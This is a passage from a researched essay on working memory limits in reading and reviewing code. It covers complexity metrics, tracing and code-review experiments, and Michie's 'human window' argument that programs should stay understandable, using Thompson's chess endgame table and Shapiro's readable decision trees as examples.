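Both versions of the rule limit the number of boxes, but much of the difficulty may come from the arrows. In IDEF0, a box can have any number of inputs, and its output can feed any other box, so six boxes allow 30 different connections from one box to another. If Halford's group is right that difficulty depends on how many variables interact, six boxes in a chain should be easier to follow than four that all affect one another. Authors can bundle several arrows into one with a general label, but a reader who needs to know which of them matters has to look at a lower-level diagram.

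The IDEF0 standard also recommends a review procedure in which reviewers write comments on copies of the diagrams, the author answers each comment in writing, and the project keeps the old versions. Reviewers can then consult these records instead of relying on memory alone, which would help with a diagram of any size.

### Ten paths

In *A Complexity Measure* (1976), Thomas McCabe proposed counting the routes that a computer can take through a procedure. He drew the procedure as a graph, with a node for each block of statements and an edge for each possible move from one block to another. The procedure's cyclomatic complexity is the number of edges, minus the number of nodes, plus two. The Python function below adds up the fees on accounts that are both active and overdue.

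```python
def overdue_fees(accounts):
    total = 0
    for account in accounts:
        if account.active:
            if account.overdue:
                total += account.fee
    return total
```

The graph has six nodes: setting the total to zero, the loop, the two tests, the addition and the return. It has eight edges. One leads into the loop, two lead out of the loop, two out of each test, and one from the addition back to the loop. The complexity is 8 − 6 + 2 = 4. Counting the three decisions and adding one gives the same answer more quickly.

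The result is the number of independent paths, which can be combined to make every other path. A tester could cover them with four cases: no accounts, an inactive account, an active account that is not overdue, and an active account that is overdue.

McCabe recommended a ceiling of ten, which he called "reasonable, but not magical". He based it on experience and on how much testing a procedure would need, not on the capacity of memory. He made an exception for long lists of independent cases, which score highly but are easy to read. Ten is still a common setting. Ruff, a widely used Python code checker, uses it by default when programmers turn on its complexity check.

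Cyclomatic complexity gives sequential and nested tests the same score, though they may require a reader to keep different amounts in mind. Nine yes-or-no tests score ten whether they come one after another or are nested one inside another, but the sequence allows 2⁹ = 512 routes through the code and the nested version allows only ten. Despite having fewer routes, the nested version may well be harder to read, because a reader at the innermost line has to know the outcome of all nine tests.

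Yourdon and Constantine argued that people have more trouble with nesting than with lists. They compared nested code to the sentence "The girl the boy the dog bit hit cried", and put the limit at two or three levels of nesting.

### Charging for nesting

In *Cognitive Complexity* (2018), G. Ann Campbell of SonarSource, a company that makes tools for checking code, proposed a score that takes nesting into account. It adds one point for each structure that interrupts reading from top to bottom, such as a loop or a test, plus another point for each level of nesting around it. In the function above, the loop adds 1, the first test adds 2 because it is inside the loop, and the second test adds 3 because it is inside both, for a total of 6.

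A programmer can write the same function without putting one test inside the other, either by joining the two tests with "and" or by making the loop skip an account as soon as it fails either test.

| Version | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One test inside the other | 4 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| Skipping accounts that fail a test | 4 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
| Tests joined with "and" | 4 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |

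The cyclomatic figures count each condition separately, as McCabe proposed, so they do not change. Under Campbell's rules, an unbroken series of conditions joined with "and" adds one point however long it is. This fits Halford's theory, since a reader can check such conditions one at a time. Campbell based the point values on programmers' judgment of what makes code hard to follow, and no memory experiment shows that a test two levels down is three times as demanding as one at the top. In most languages, SonarSource's tools warn about functions that score more than 15, a threshold that is also the designers' choice.

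### What the scores predict

In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (2020), Marvin Muñoz Barón, Marvin Wyrich and Stefan Wagner tested the score against data from ten earlier studies. The data covered 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 judgments or measurements of how well people understood them. People took longer to understand code with a higher score (an average correlation of 0.54) and rated it somewhat lower for ease of understanding (−0.29). The correlation between the score and correct answers was only −0.13, and the results conflicted across studies.

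A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation in time, and a correlation of −0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in correctness. A manager can therefore use the score to estimate roughly how long a review will take, but it gives almost no indication of whether the reviewer will get it right. Correctness matters more when a limit is meant to let people check a program.

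Much of the link between Cognitive Complexity and the time people take to understand code may come from the code's length. In a 2023 paper, Luigi Lavazza and colleagues used data from earlier experiments to compare Cognitive Complexity with older measures, including cyclomatic complexity and the number of lines. Cognitive Complexity correlated with understanding about as well as the older measures did, and adding it to a statistical model hardly improved the predictions. It seems reasonable to score nested code as more complex, but on this evidence doing so has not produced a better measure.

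In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019), Simone Scalabrino and colleagues compared 121 measures of code, its documentation and its readers with 444 evaluations by 63 developers. None of the measures captured how well the developers understood the code. Combining several measures helped a little, but not enough for practical use.

Norman Peitek and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of 19 people while they read short programs, and compared the scans with 41 measures of code complexity. The measures explained the readers' difficulties only to a limited degree. Working memory seemed to be under most strain when the code had a large vocabulary, meaning many different names and symbols, which neither McCabe's score nor Campbell's counts.

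### Values that are not on the screen

Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, has a coding rule that does count names. Linux kernel documentation's *Linux kernel coding style* limits a function to between five and ten local variables, which are named values that exist only while the function runs. The stated reason is that a human brain can easily keep track of "about 7 different things", but the guide cites no source for the number. It also says that a function should fit on one or two screens of 24 lines, and that code needing more than three levels of indentation should be rewritten. The guide makes an exception for long but simple lists of cases, as McCabe did.

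One objection to using Miller's seven here is that code stays on the screen, unlike the list in a span test. A reader who can see the names of all ten variables doesn't have to memorise them, so a limit based on unaided recall would be much too strict.

But the screen shows only the names of the variables, not their current values. In the function above, the line that adds a fee looks the same on every pass through the loop, and the text doesn't show what the total is by the third account. Dijkstra described this as a gap between a program's text, which is spread out in space, and its computation, which unfolds in time. In his remainder program, *r* is smaller than *dd* before and after the pair of statements but not always between them, so a reader also has to know how far the computation has got. Yourdon and Constantine proposed measuring the burden by the number of statements over which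 a reader has to remember a value. Their example is a value that a module loads in its second instruction and does not use until its 147th.

This reply makes a memory limit relevant again, but it does not support a limit on the number of variables in a function. Three variables that affect one another over fifty lines are much harder to keep track of than ten that each matter for only two adjacent lines, yet the three easily satisfy the Linux rule. Experiments in which people trace code by hand come closer to measuring this kind of load.

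Reducing the number of names can make a procedure call harder to understand. Yourdon and Constantine compared six ways of calling a procedure that finds the distance between two points. They judged the easiest to be the call that lists all four coordinates and the result, five names in all. They thought the call that lists nothing was the hardest, because the reader has to search the rest of the program to find the coordinates.

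Sighted programmers have tools that reduce how much they need to remember, such as a debugger's "watch windows", which display the values of variables as a program runs. Speicher and Chandrasekar (2025), in *Theoretical basis for code presentation*, point out that these windows are inaccessible to blind programmers, who have to remember the values or find another way to track them. Blind programmers also have to remember where they are in the code and how deeply it is nested. These demands make their task much closer to a memory span test than a sighted reader's task is.

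Speicher and Chandrasekar cite the current estimate that working memory holds three to five chunks, and propose software that would show a blind programmer a simplified version of any code. This version would have no nesting and as few variables in use and unfinished procedure calls as possible. They offer no experiment showing that it helps.

It also conflicts with the older advice. Yourdon and Constantine would divide a large module into smaller ones, and the Linux guide recommends moving parts of a long function into helper functions. Each new procedure shortens the code being read, but adds a call to follow and a place to return to. If the procedure's name is accurate, most readers don't need to follow the call, but a reviewer looking for errors can't assume the name is accurate and has to follow the call at least once.

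## How much program state a reader of code can remember

To work out by hand what a program prints, a reader has to trace it by mentally carrying out each instruction on particular values. While tracing, the reader has to remember the program's state, meaning the current value of each variable and the point the computation has reached. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) measured how much of this state people can hold and how they cope when they can look back at the code.

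The three Stanford researchers ran four online experiments, each with 15 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants first had to pass a short test of tracing Python code, and the instructions prohibited pen and paper.

### Remembering values

In the first experiment, people saw ten assignments such as `x = 4`, one at a time for two seconds each, and then had to give the value of each variable. The questions came in random order, because people in a pilot study had memorised the names and the values as two separate lists. The variable names were single letters in some trials and common nouns such as "cave" and "tax" in others.

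People recalled an average of 6.5 out of ten values when they were paired with letters and 7.2 when they were paired with nouns. Crichton and colleagues had expected about five, the usual result in earlier studies of word pairs. They had also expected nouns to be easier to remember than letters, but the difference was not statistically significant. Every value was a single digit, so a blind guess is right one time in ten. Someone who remembers *k* pairs and guesses the rest will score *k* + (10 − *k*)/10 on average, so the two scores correspond to about 6.1 and 6.9 remembered pairs.

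Crichton and colleagues sum this up as about seven pairs, more than Cowan's estimate of three to five chunks. Their figure is closer to an ordinary memory span than to capacity in Cowan's sense, because participants had 20 seconds with nothing else to do and could repeat the pairs silently or invent links between them, which Cowan's method is meant to prevent. At least one of the earlier studies also gave people a distracting task before asking for the answers.

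The average also combines people with very different scores. Five of the 15 participants averaged nine or better with both kinds of name, and might have remembered more if there had been more than ten pairs. Nobody supervised them, so some of the highest scorers may have written the values down.

The second experiment added arithmetic. People saw a program one line at a time, typed the value of the new variable, and then lost sight of the line. A program might begin like this:

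```python
p = 2 + 5
k = p - 4
m = k + p
s = m + k
```

By the fourth line, a participant has to remember that `m` is 10 and `k` is 3 to get the answer, 13. Each trial ended at the first wrong answer or after eleven lines. Crichton and colleagues excluded one person who usually failed on the first line. The other 14 got to line 7.9 on average, counting a perfect trial as line 12.

The researchers estimated capacity by subtracting two from this figure. Someone who fails on line 8 has seen seven earlier variables and, on the simplest assumption, has forgotten one of them, which leaves six. The average capacity is then 7.9 − 2 = 5.9 variables. This rough estimate may be too high, because each line uses at most two earlier variables and a person may have forgotten others that the line didn't use, or too low, because a person who adds wrongly may have forgotten nothing.

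Crichton and colleagues predicted that arithmetic would reduce capacity. The drop from 6.5 to 5.9 was not significant, and they concluded that single-digit arithmetic does not reduce capacity. That conclusion is too strong, because with about 15 people in each experiment and such wide variation among them, a real reduction could easily have gone undetected. The two experiments also scored capacity in different ways.

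The wrong answers are more informative than the average. Someone who answers 17 for the fourth line above probably remembers the values 10, 7 and 3 but has mixed up which variable holds which value, and so added `m` to `p` instead of `k`. Crichton and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a substitution error if swapping variables could have produced it, and as a miscalculation otherwise. Of 101 errors, 53 were substitutions and 48 were miscalculations. The median miscalculation came at about line 3 or 4 and the median substitution at line 7, as one would expect if an overloaded memory caused the swaps.

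Some of that difference may come from the scoring. On line 4, a person could have swapped in only one other variable, but on line 9 they could have swapped in any of six, so a mistake in addition is more likely to match a swap by chance. Even so, the errors fit Oberauer's view that people tend to lose the links between items before they lose the items. A reader who has swapped two values may carry on without noticing, while one who has forgotten a value knows to look it up again.

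### Looking back at the code

Most readers of code can look back, and they don't all use the page in the same way. Take this program:

```python
a = 5
b = a + 4
c = 2
print(b - c + a)
```

A linear reader starts at the top, as the computer does, and remembers that `a` is 5, `b` is 9 and `c` is 2. By the last line, the reader knows all three values and can work out the answer, 12. An on-demand reader starts at the last line and looks up each variable when it is needed. The reader goes to the second line for `b`, finds that it depends on `a`, and goes to the first line. At that moment the reader has few values to remember but has to keep track of a path: `a` is needed for `b`, which is needed for the last line, which also needs `c`.

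In the third experiment, the software blurred the right-hand side of each assignment until the participant moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could see what each person was reading. They treated a return to an earlier line as a sign of forgetting. They excluded three people who got fewer than a fifth of the answers right, which left 12 participants. People worked on demand in 55% of trials and linearly in 45%, and nine of the 12 used the same method at least 70% of the time.

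Crichton and colleagues predicted that on-demand readers would lose track of their path and go back to the lines that combine variables, such as `b = a + 4`. They expected linear readers to forget early values and go back to the lines that set constants, such as `a = 5`. On-demand readers did go back more often to the combining lines, with 2.1 more returns to each one than to each constant. But linear readers also returned more often to the combining lines, by 0.63, which contradicts the second prediction. The paper nevertheless describes the results as supporting both predictions.

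On-demand readers made 1.37 more returns per line overall. Crichton and colleagues inferred that keeping track of a path is harder than remembering values. But readers don't necessarily return to a line because they forgot it. Someone who leaves `b = a + 4` to look up `a` may not bother to remember the 4, because looking again takes only a moment. On-demand readers use the page as external memory, so they would return more often even if they could remember everything.

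The fourth experiment used programs made of functions and showed participants only one function at a time, which they chose from a row of randomly ordered buttons. Crichton and colleagues expected most people to read on demand, starting with the main function and following its calls. But the 14 remaining participants started elsewhere in 54% of trials, and many clicked through the functions one after another and put the answer together at the end. The researchers found this "somewhat bewildering". The number of returns did not differ significantly between the two methods, and the researchers' predictions about which functions people would revisit also failed. One likely reason is that the buttons didn't show which function called which, so nobody could work upwards from the simplest ones.

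People also jump between parts of ordinary code as they read it. *What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?*, an eye-tracking study from 2020, describes earlier work in which programmers read code less linearly than prose, and experts read it less linearly than novices.

The artificial programs in all four experiments contained only whole numbers, never changed a variable after setting it, and had no loops or conditions. Real code is harder in those respects, but it usually has a purpose, and a reader who recognises a familiar sorting method can treat many lines as one chunk. Tracing also covers only one set of inputs. To check that code is always right, a reviewer has to reason about properties, such as that `x + 1` is greater than 1 whenever `x` is positive. Crichton and colleagues expect this to demand more working memory than tracing with numbers, but they did not test it.

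### Memory capacity and code review

If working memory limits how many defects reviewers can find, reviewers with more of it should find more. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested this in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), using real changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. Fifty people, mostly professional developers, reviewed one small change and two large ones in a web browser, with the old and new code side by side. The changes contained 22 defects, most of which the researchers had planted.

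Six of the defects were classed as delocalized, meaning that a reviewer has to combine information from different parts of the code to find them. In the small change, for example, one procedure expects a column's old position followed by its new one, but a call elsewhere passes the new position first. Each piece of code looks correct on its own. The other 16 defects, such as a misspelled message or a wrong boundary in a test, were each visible in one place.

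Afterwards, 45 of the reviewers took an operation span test, in which they remembered letters while doing sums. Baum and colleagues compared memory scores with the number of defects found using Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on how people rank. The correlation was 0.24 for delocalized defects and −0.01 for other defects. Ignoring ties, 0.24 means that in about 62% of pairs of reviewers, the one with the better memory score also found more delocalized defects.

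So working memory capacity mattered only where reviewers had to bring separate passages together, and even there it was far from decisive. Some reviewers with high scores found few delocalized defects, though hardly anyone with a low score found many. Time spent reviewing was a better predictor (0.44), and so was how often people reviewed code in their jobs (0.31). In a statistical model that combined these factors, scoring ten points higher on the 50-point memory test was associated with the same increase in delocalized defects found as reviewing for 40 more minutes. Reviewers spent about an hour on average, so someone with an ordinary memory who takes longer may do as well as a hurried reviewer with an excellent one.

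The correlation comes from one sample and six defects, and the researchers could not change anyone's working memory capacity to test whether performance changed with it. The sample may also have hidden part of the effect, because half the reviewers scored 45 or more out of 50, which made the highest scorers hard to tell apart.

The size of the change made a bigger difference. In a small change that showed 31 lines of new code, 76% of reviewers spotted swapped arguments like those in the column example. In a larger change that showed 490 lines, only 32% to 40% found each of two defects of the same kind. Baum and colleagues found no significant sign that the larger change affected people with lower memory scores more, as would be expected if overloaded memory were the cause. Reviewers may have read the long change less carefully.

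Other kinds of memory test may not predict performance. *Developers' Visuo-spatial Mental Model and Program Comprehension* (2023) used the Corsi test, in which people reproduce a sequence of positions on a set of blocks. Scores had almost no relation to how accurately or quickly people completed tasks that required understanding code.

### Eye movements and brain activity

In *NRevisit*, Hao, Durães and colleagues (2025) looked for more direct signs of strain by recording the eye movements and brain waves of 35 programmers as they read four Java programs of up to 50 lines. The number of times people returned to a region of code correlated closely (0.91 to 0.99) with their mental load, as estimated from brain waves. This supports Crichton's use of rereading as a sign of mental effort. It doesn't show that people have forgotten anything because, as Hao and colleagues point out, they also reread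 code to confirm their understanding.

Peitek, Apel and colleagues, in *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, the 2021 brain-scanning study that linked a large vocabulary to working memory, also examined data flow. Their measure counts the dependencies between places where a program sets a value and places where it uses one, which comes closer to what a tracer has to remember than a count of paths does. Two of their 16 programs have the same cyclomatic complexity:

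| Program | Cyclomatic complexity | Data-flow score | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for a hurricane | 7 | 13 | 100% | 21.5 seconds |
| Sorting four elements | 7 | 61 | 79% | 41.4 seconds |

Across all 16 programs, people gave fewer correct answers when the data-flow score was higher (a correlation of −0.41), while cyclomatic complexity had almost no correlation with correct answers (−0.09). Higher data-flow scores also correlated with more activity in a brain area associated with attention and working memory. However, programs with higher data-flow scores tended to be longer, and the number of lines predicted correct answers slightly better (−0.46), so the study can't show that data flow, rather than length, made them hard.

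After the scan, the readers sorted the programs by difficulty. Their ratings were the best predictor of correct answers, with a correlation of −0.77. They seem to have known when they were struggling, like the academics whose confidence fell as Halford's graphs became more complex.

Activity at the front of the brain rose when people had to memorise variables, according to two 2014 studies cited in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026). But reading code involves more than memory. In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020) scanned expert programmers as they read code and as they did a separate memory task, and found that understanding code draws on a network that also serves formal logic. This fits the earlier evidence that holding items in mind and reasoning about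 them are partly separate abilities.

Centaur is a language model that psychologists trained on people's answers in 160 experiments, including simple memory tasks. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) used it to predict people's answers in nine studies of reading code. Its predictions were closer to the real answers than those of Llama 3.1, the model the psychologists built it from. Some pattern in how people behave in laboratory tasks therefore seems to carry over to reading code, but the result doesn't show whether a memory limit is responsible.

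### Tools that show the state

Crichton and colleagues suggest that software should point out code that demands too much of a reader's working memory. A variable is live from the line that sets it until the last line that uses it, and a tool can count how many are live at once. In the four-line program above, all three variables are live at the end. The researchers ran such a count on Python's standard library and found functions with up to 18 variables live at once. Unlike the Linux limit on variables in a function, this count leaves out variables the reader no longer needs.

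They recommend defining each variable close to where the program uses it, to keep the count down, and write that their work confirms the value of this common advice. Their third experiment does not support that claim. It found no significant difference in rereading between programs with definitions and uses as close together as possible and programs with them as far apart as possible. Seven lines may be too few for distance to matter.

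They also want editors to support both ways of reading. A linear reader needs a list of the variables defined so far. The editor for the proof language Lean already provides one, though it shows types instead of values. An on-demand reader needs help retracing a path, and DrRacket, an editor for the Racket language, draws lines from a variable to every place that uses it. For reviewers, they propose a place to write temporary notes beside the code, which GitHub's review page lacked. *CrossCode* (2023), which describes a tool for displaying program execution, cites the two reading strategies as a reason to let programmers choose how they view that execution.

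Crichton's group did not test any of these proposals, and the evidence for similar tools is indirect. *Wandercode* (2024) tested a new way of displaying code recommendations, designed to put less information on the screen. People who used it finished their tasks faster and reported much less mental effort than people who used an ordinary tool. But the tool helps people explore code and does not display the values of variables.

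Baum and colleagues tried to help code reviewers by reordering the parts of a change. They reasoned that reviewers would have less to remember if related parts appeared together, ideally on the same screen. Among 18 reviewers who each saw one well-ordered change and one badly ordered one, with files kept whole, the median was 8.7 defects found an hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one. The gap was wider among the 11 with below-median memory scores (10.1 against 5.3), which fits their reasoning, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a second comparison, where the order could break up files, the good order had a higher median but a slightly lower mean.

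A more direct remedy is to show the reader the values. *Tracers for debugging and program exploration* (2026) describes a tool that runs a program and lists every statement in execution order, with the value of each variable beside it. A line inside a loop appears once for each pass, so the reader no longer has to remember how far the loop has got or what a running total was on the third pass. This should prevent substitution errors for the run shown. To check whether the program is right for other inputs, a reviewer still has to reason about values that the trace does not contain.

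## Michie's human window and the chess program that masters could not follow

In 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories demonstrated a chess program that played a single type of ending, king and queen against king and rook. It chose each move by looking it up in a table of about four million positions, so a tracing tool would have shown almost nothing. Two chess masters played against it from winning positions and could not win. Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Edinburgh, used the episode to argue that computers should solve problems in ways that people can follow, within what he called the human window.

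### Thompson's table

Michie and Johnston explain in *The Creative Computer* (1984) that nobody had a complete set of rules for playing this ending, so Thompson had the computer work backwards from positions where the game is over. The computer first found every position from which the player with the queen could reach one of these in a single move. It then found the positions in which every move by the other player allowed such a win. It repeated these steps until it had worked out the outcome of every position and the best move in each.

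With best play, the side with the queen wins from all but a few starting positions, and masters could normally rely on beating a human opponent. Thompson gave his program the rook and had it choose the moves that would delay defeat longest. At a conference in Toronto, he invited two International Masters, former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and Canadian champion Lawrence Day, to play the side with the queen. Neither could win, even after many attempts.

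Players are usually taught to keep the rook next to its king, which can protect it from the queen, but the program repeatedly separated them. Berliner and Day wanted to know why. Thompson could tell them only that the moves were in the table.

### What masters knew about the ending

The grandmaster Walter Browne later played two games against Belle, Thompson's chess program, which used the same kind of table. Jansen (1992) analysed both games with his own complete table in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*. Browne began from one of the hardest positions, which takes 31 moves to win against perfect defence. He had to win within 50 moves, which left him 19 to spare.

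In the first game, Browne had wasted 23 moves by the time he stopped at move 45, and would have needed 54 in all to win. After a week of intensive preparation he tried again from virtually the same position, wasted 19 moves, and won on move 50. (Jansen dates the challenge to 1977, but *Browne v Belle*, by the chess blogger DavidMMIX, dates the win to 1978.) It is hard to tell how much the week's study taught him, because he made 12 mistakes in each game and approached the win at much the same pace for the first 31 moves of both. Jansen thought Browne might have been slightly lucky to find the repeating pattern of moves that finished the second game.

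Jansen also analysed 24 games between masters that reached this ending, all won by the player with the queen. These players wasted an average of 0.72 of a move per turn, so against perfect defence they would have come only 0.28 of a move closer to winning each turn. At that rate, 50 moves are enough only for positions within 14 moves of the end. But the players with the rook wasted 0.83 of a move per turn, which more than offset their opponents' errors. Jansen suggests that people thought the ending was easy because masters had been winning it against opponents who made as many errors as they did.

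Jansen checked the analysis in two endgame books, which were written with a board to look at and more time than players have during a game. The analysis was nearly always right for positions less than ten moves from the end, but in the few deeper positions the recommended moves wasted about half a move per turn for each side. Forgetting things during a game was therefore not the only problem.

Players' rules of thumb caused some of the trouble. Giving check, for example, is a good rule close to the end. But Jansen found that in positions roughly 10 to 28 moves from the end, a player who followed it was usually less likely to find the best move than one who chose at random. Attacking the rook was a poor rule at any distance. Players had presumably learned these habits against people, who often overlook threats.

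The ending may not have any simple rules that work. Jansen examined a chart of the number of moves to a win for each square the queen could stand on, with the other pieces fixed. Some patterns were clear, but many of the numbers looked random, and explaining them would have meant laying out a large part of the calculation. He concluded that people cannot easily compress the ending into rules or chunks. His results suggest that some of the difficulty came from the ending itself, and not only from the way Thompson's program stored its knowledge, which Michie and Johnston had blamed. A program that explained its moves in familiar concepts might have had to play worse.

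### Between a table and a search

A program can often calculate less by using more memory. Michie and Johnston give the example of a schoolchild who finds square roots hard to work out but squares easy. The child could square every number likely to be needed, write down the results in order, and look up any root in the list. Thompson's program was an extreme case of this approach. It used a vast memory and did almost no calculation during play, so the only explanation available for a move was the table entry itself.

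Most chess programs of the time instead stored little and worked out each move by looking ahead through possible continuations. Such a program can report every step of its calculation, but the report may contain a million positions, or a hundred million. Michie and Johnston compare its user to the operators during the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, who they say made more mistakes because alarms, meter readings and printouts overwhelmed them.

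The human window is the band between these extremes, where a program needs about as much memory and calculation as a person can manage. A program outside the window may perform extremely well, as Thompson's did. Michie and Johnston thought that adding a friendlier display to such a program would not help. They compared it to handing out telescopes in Dover so that people could see the Eiffel Tower, when the curve of the Earth would still block the view. In their view, the program itself had to work with concepts that its users already had.

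Michie and Johnston wanted programs to meet this standard of openness only when a problem is so hard that people and machines have to work on it together, or when lives or the economy depend on the answer. A manager whose scheduling program produces good schedules has little reason to look inside it. They mention a program that diagnosed acute abdominal pain but could not explain its conclusions. It could have saved lives, but doctors used it only under pressure from their superiors.

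Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie at Edinburgh, gives an industrial example in his doctoral thesis, *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983). Output at a Hoogovens steel mill dropped abruptly in 1975 after the company installed a highly automated control system. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the theory behind the control programs, so they stood back until something was clearly going wrong. By then it was too late to help much, and the mill produced less than plants with older controls. This supports Michie's view that people need to understand a system they are supposed to correct. It is weaker evidence for a limit on memory and calculation, because operators who didn't know the theory might have had the same trouble with a very small program.

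### Seven addresses

Michie and Johnston include a table of estimates to show how slow and small the human brain is compared with a computer:

| Property of the brain | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Information carried by any one input or output channel | 30 bits per second |
| Most information a person can explicitly store by the age of 50 | 10¹⁰ bits |
| Mental discriminations during intellectual work | 18 per second |
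| Addresses held in short-term memory | 7 |
| Time to reach a chunk in long-term memory | 2 seconds |
| Transfer of a chunk's elements from long-term to short-term memory | 3 elements per second |

An address here is a pointer to something stored elsewhere, so the fourth estimate is Miller's seven chunks in computing terms. Michie and Johnston put the error in the estimates at around 50%. Muggleton and Michie reprinted the table in 1996 in *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*. They listed Miller among the table's main sources and put the error at around 30%, without explaining the change. Cowan's later estimate of four chunks is within 50% of seven (3.5 to 10.5) but not within 30% (4.9 to 9.1).

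Nobody can follow a deep search because it covers too many positions for a person to read. At 18 discriminations per second, a person would need more than 15 hours to read through a million positions, even if each position needed only one discrimination.

Michie and Johnston object to the lookup table because it contains no concepts, and none of the six numbers measures that. The table's four million moves come to some 20 million bits, since choosing among the 20 to 25 moves that the queen's side typically has takes about five bits. That is only 0.2% of what the brain can supposedly store by the age of 50. But someone who memorised the whole table would be no better able than Thompson to give a reason for a move.

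They also did not use the seven addresses to work out how large a program should be. They drew the window as a gap on a line with no units. A later proposal, the cognitive window, defined bounds that an experiment could test.

### The case for letting machines be different

Michie and Johnston consider an objection to their own argument and call it the technomorphic view. On this view, brains and computers are good at different things, so the best method for one will seldom be the best for the other. A chess champion cannot search a million positions mentally, and a weather forecaster cannot solve the necessary equations without a computer, but that is no reason to stop a machine from doing so. Programmers should therefore use the most efficient method and not copy human defects.

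They agreed that this would make the best use of the machine, but replied that efficiency is not all that matters, because people also have to work with the program and take over when it fails. They accepted that a program might have to perform less well to be understandable, and thought this worthwhile because computers, unlike people, were getting cheaper. That answers the complaint about computing costs, but it is less persuasive when a more understandable program gives more wrong answers, since a doctor might reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis to one that is easier to follow.

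In *Cognitive emulation in expert system design*, Philip Slatter took up the same question for expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to problems such as medical diagnosis. Slatter argues against copying human thinking indiscriminately. People forget and distort what they know, have trouble with negation and probability, and can handle only a little information at a time. A program that copied these weaknesses could hardly do better than the expert it was modelled on. Yet in one study of soybean diseases, rules that a computer derived from examples already gave better diagnoses than rules obtained from an expert. Programs also often need to combine the knowledge of several specialists, whose ways of thinking can't be meaningfully averaged.

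An expert system normally has no limit on how many facts it can hold in working memory, and Slatter warned that imposing one could lose valuable information and might strike users as "perverse or irrational". This is a good argument against giving the machine human memory limits, but not against limiting how much a person has to keep in mind to follow the machine, which is closer to what Michie wanted. Slatter himself cited the human window as a case where awareness of human limits helps designers.

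He also pointed out that experts often cannot explain their own decisions, and may think of the reasons they give only afterwards. A simple program that lists the rules it applied gives a more accurate account of how it reached its conclusion. A program that faithfully copied an expert could therefore be harder to check than an ordinary expert system.

People may not use a program even if it can explain itself. Michie and Johnston praised Mycin, a medical expert system, because it could answer the question "How did you work that out?" Slatter cited it as a technical success that its intended users did not take up in their daily work. He thought that making a system reason more like a person could help people accept it, but he advised designers to copy a mental process only if ordinary methods fall short and psychologists understand the process well enough to model it. If copying it would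 seriously harm another goal, such as efficiency, he advised doing so only when nothing else can solve the problem.

### Small trees and short definitions

Shapiro looked for a way to keep a program's rules readable without giving up accuracy. He wanted them to be "brain-compatible", meaning that a person could understand them and check them by applying them mentally to any example.

Shapiro started from ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan that learns a decision tree from examples. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a decision. One of Shapiro's illustrations is a tree for deciding whether to use an umbrella. The first question is about the weather. If the weather is wet, the next question is whether the person is sheltered and, if not, the last is whether the person is already soaked. The decision is to use the umbrella only if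 both of these answers are no.

For a difficult problem, ID3 could produce a tree that was always right but that nobody could understand. Shapiro's solution, structured induction, was to have an expert divide the problem into parts first. Suppose that whether someone is sheltered depends on the wind, the width of an awning and the height of nearby buildings. The expert would treat this as a separate problem, and ID3 would learn a small tree for it from the expert's examples. The main tree would then test only whether the person is sheltered, which is the kind of abstraction Dijkstra described.

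Shapiro tested the method on two chess endings. In the harder one, White has a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. The task is to say whether White, who is to move, can win. This ending has 209,718 legal positions, and the chess masters he consulted thought nobody could ever write a full set of rules for classifying them. With help from Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, Shapiro divided the problem into nine trees on four levels, which together classified every position correctly.

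Shapiro also had ID3 learn undivided trees for the same ending, and 50 of them were completely correct too. Dividing the problem was therefore unnecessary for accuracy, but it made the result easier to read. A tree's accuracy doesn't show whether a person can check it. The result is encouraging for Michie's argument because Shapiro got readable rules without giving up any correct answers. But his trees only show whether White can win, whereas Thompson's table also gives the best move, and it covers an ending that Jansen found very hard to reduce to rules. Shapiro's method also depends on an expert to divide the problem, since ID3 did not discover useful parts such as "sheltered" by itself.

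Two researchers who later worked with Michie on chess used Miller's number to limit the size of definitions in a program, though Shapiro had not used it to decide how big a tree could be. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Michael Bain*, Michie employed Bain at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, where Bain worked on machine learning with Stephen Muggleton and others. In *Learning Optimal Chess Strategies*, Bain and Muggleton had a computer learn logic programs for endgame positions no more than one move from the end. A logic program defines each named relation, called a predicate, with one or more if-then rules, called clauses. Bain and Muggleton informally limited each predicate to 7 ± 2 clauses because they took that to be the capacity of short-term memory.

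The cap has the same weakness as the Linux limit on variables, because it counts pieces of text and not how many things a reader has to consider together. The clauses of a predicate are usually alternatives. If one clause covers a king in check from a rook and another covers check from a queen, a reader can verify each without remembering the other. The cap also doesn't limit the number of variables or conditions in a clause, or the number of predicates in a program. But like Ross's limit of six boxes, it encourages people to divide a long definition into named parts.

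### Two layers

By 1996, Michie no longer expected an entire program to be understandable. He and Muggleton proposed the duality principle, which holds that software that deals with people should have two connected layers. The lower layer is ordinary code, written for speed and accuracy. The upper layer describes in logic what the program is for and what it is doing, in a form that users can question while the program runs.

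Their example is an electronic diary. Suppose someone has a meeting every Thursday at four o'clock for eight weeks. The better diaries of the time could repeat an entry, but users could not tell them to skip public holidays or a child's birthday. Nor did the diaries have any notion that one person cannot be in two distant places at once. In Muggleton and Michie's version, the user would click on a few dates when the meeting takes place and a few when it does not. A learning program would then suggest a rule that fits them, which might look like this:

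```prolog
meeting(Day) :-
    thursday(Day),
    in_project(Day),
    not(public_holiday(Day)),
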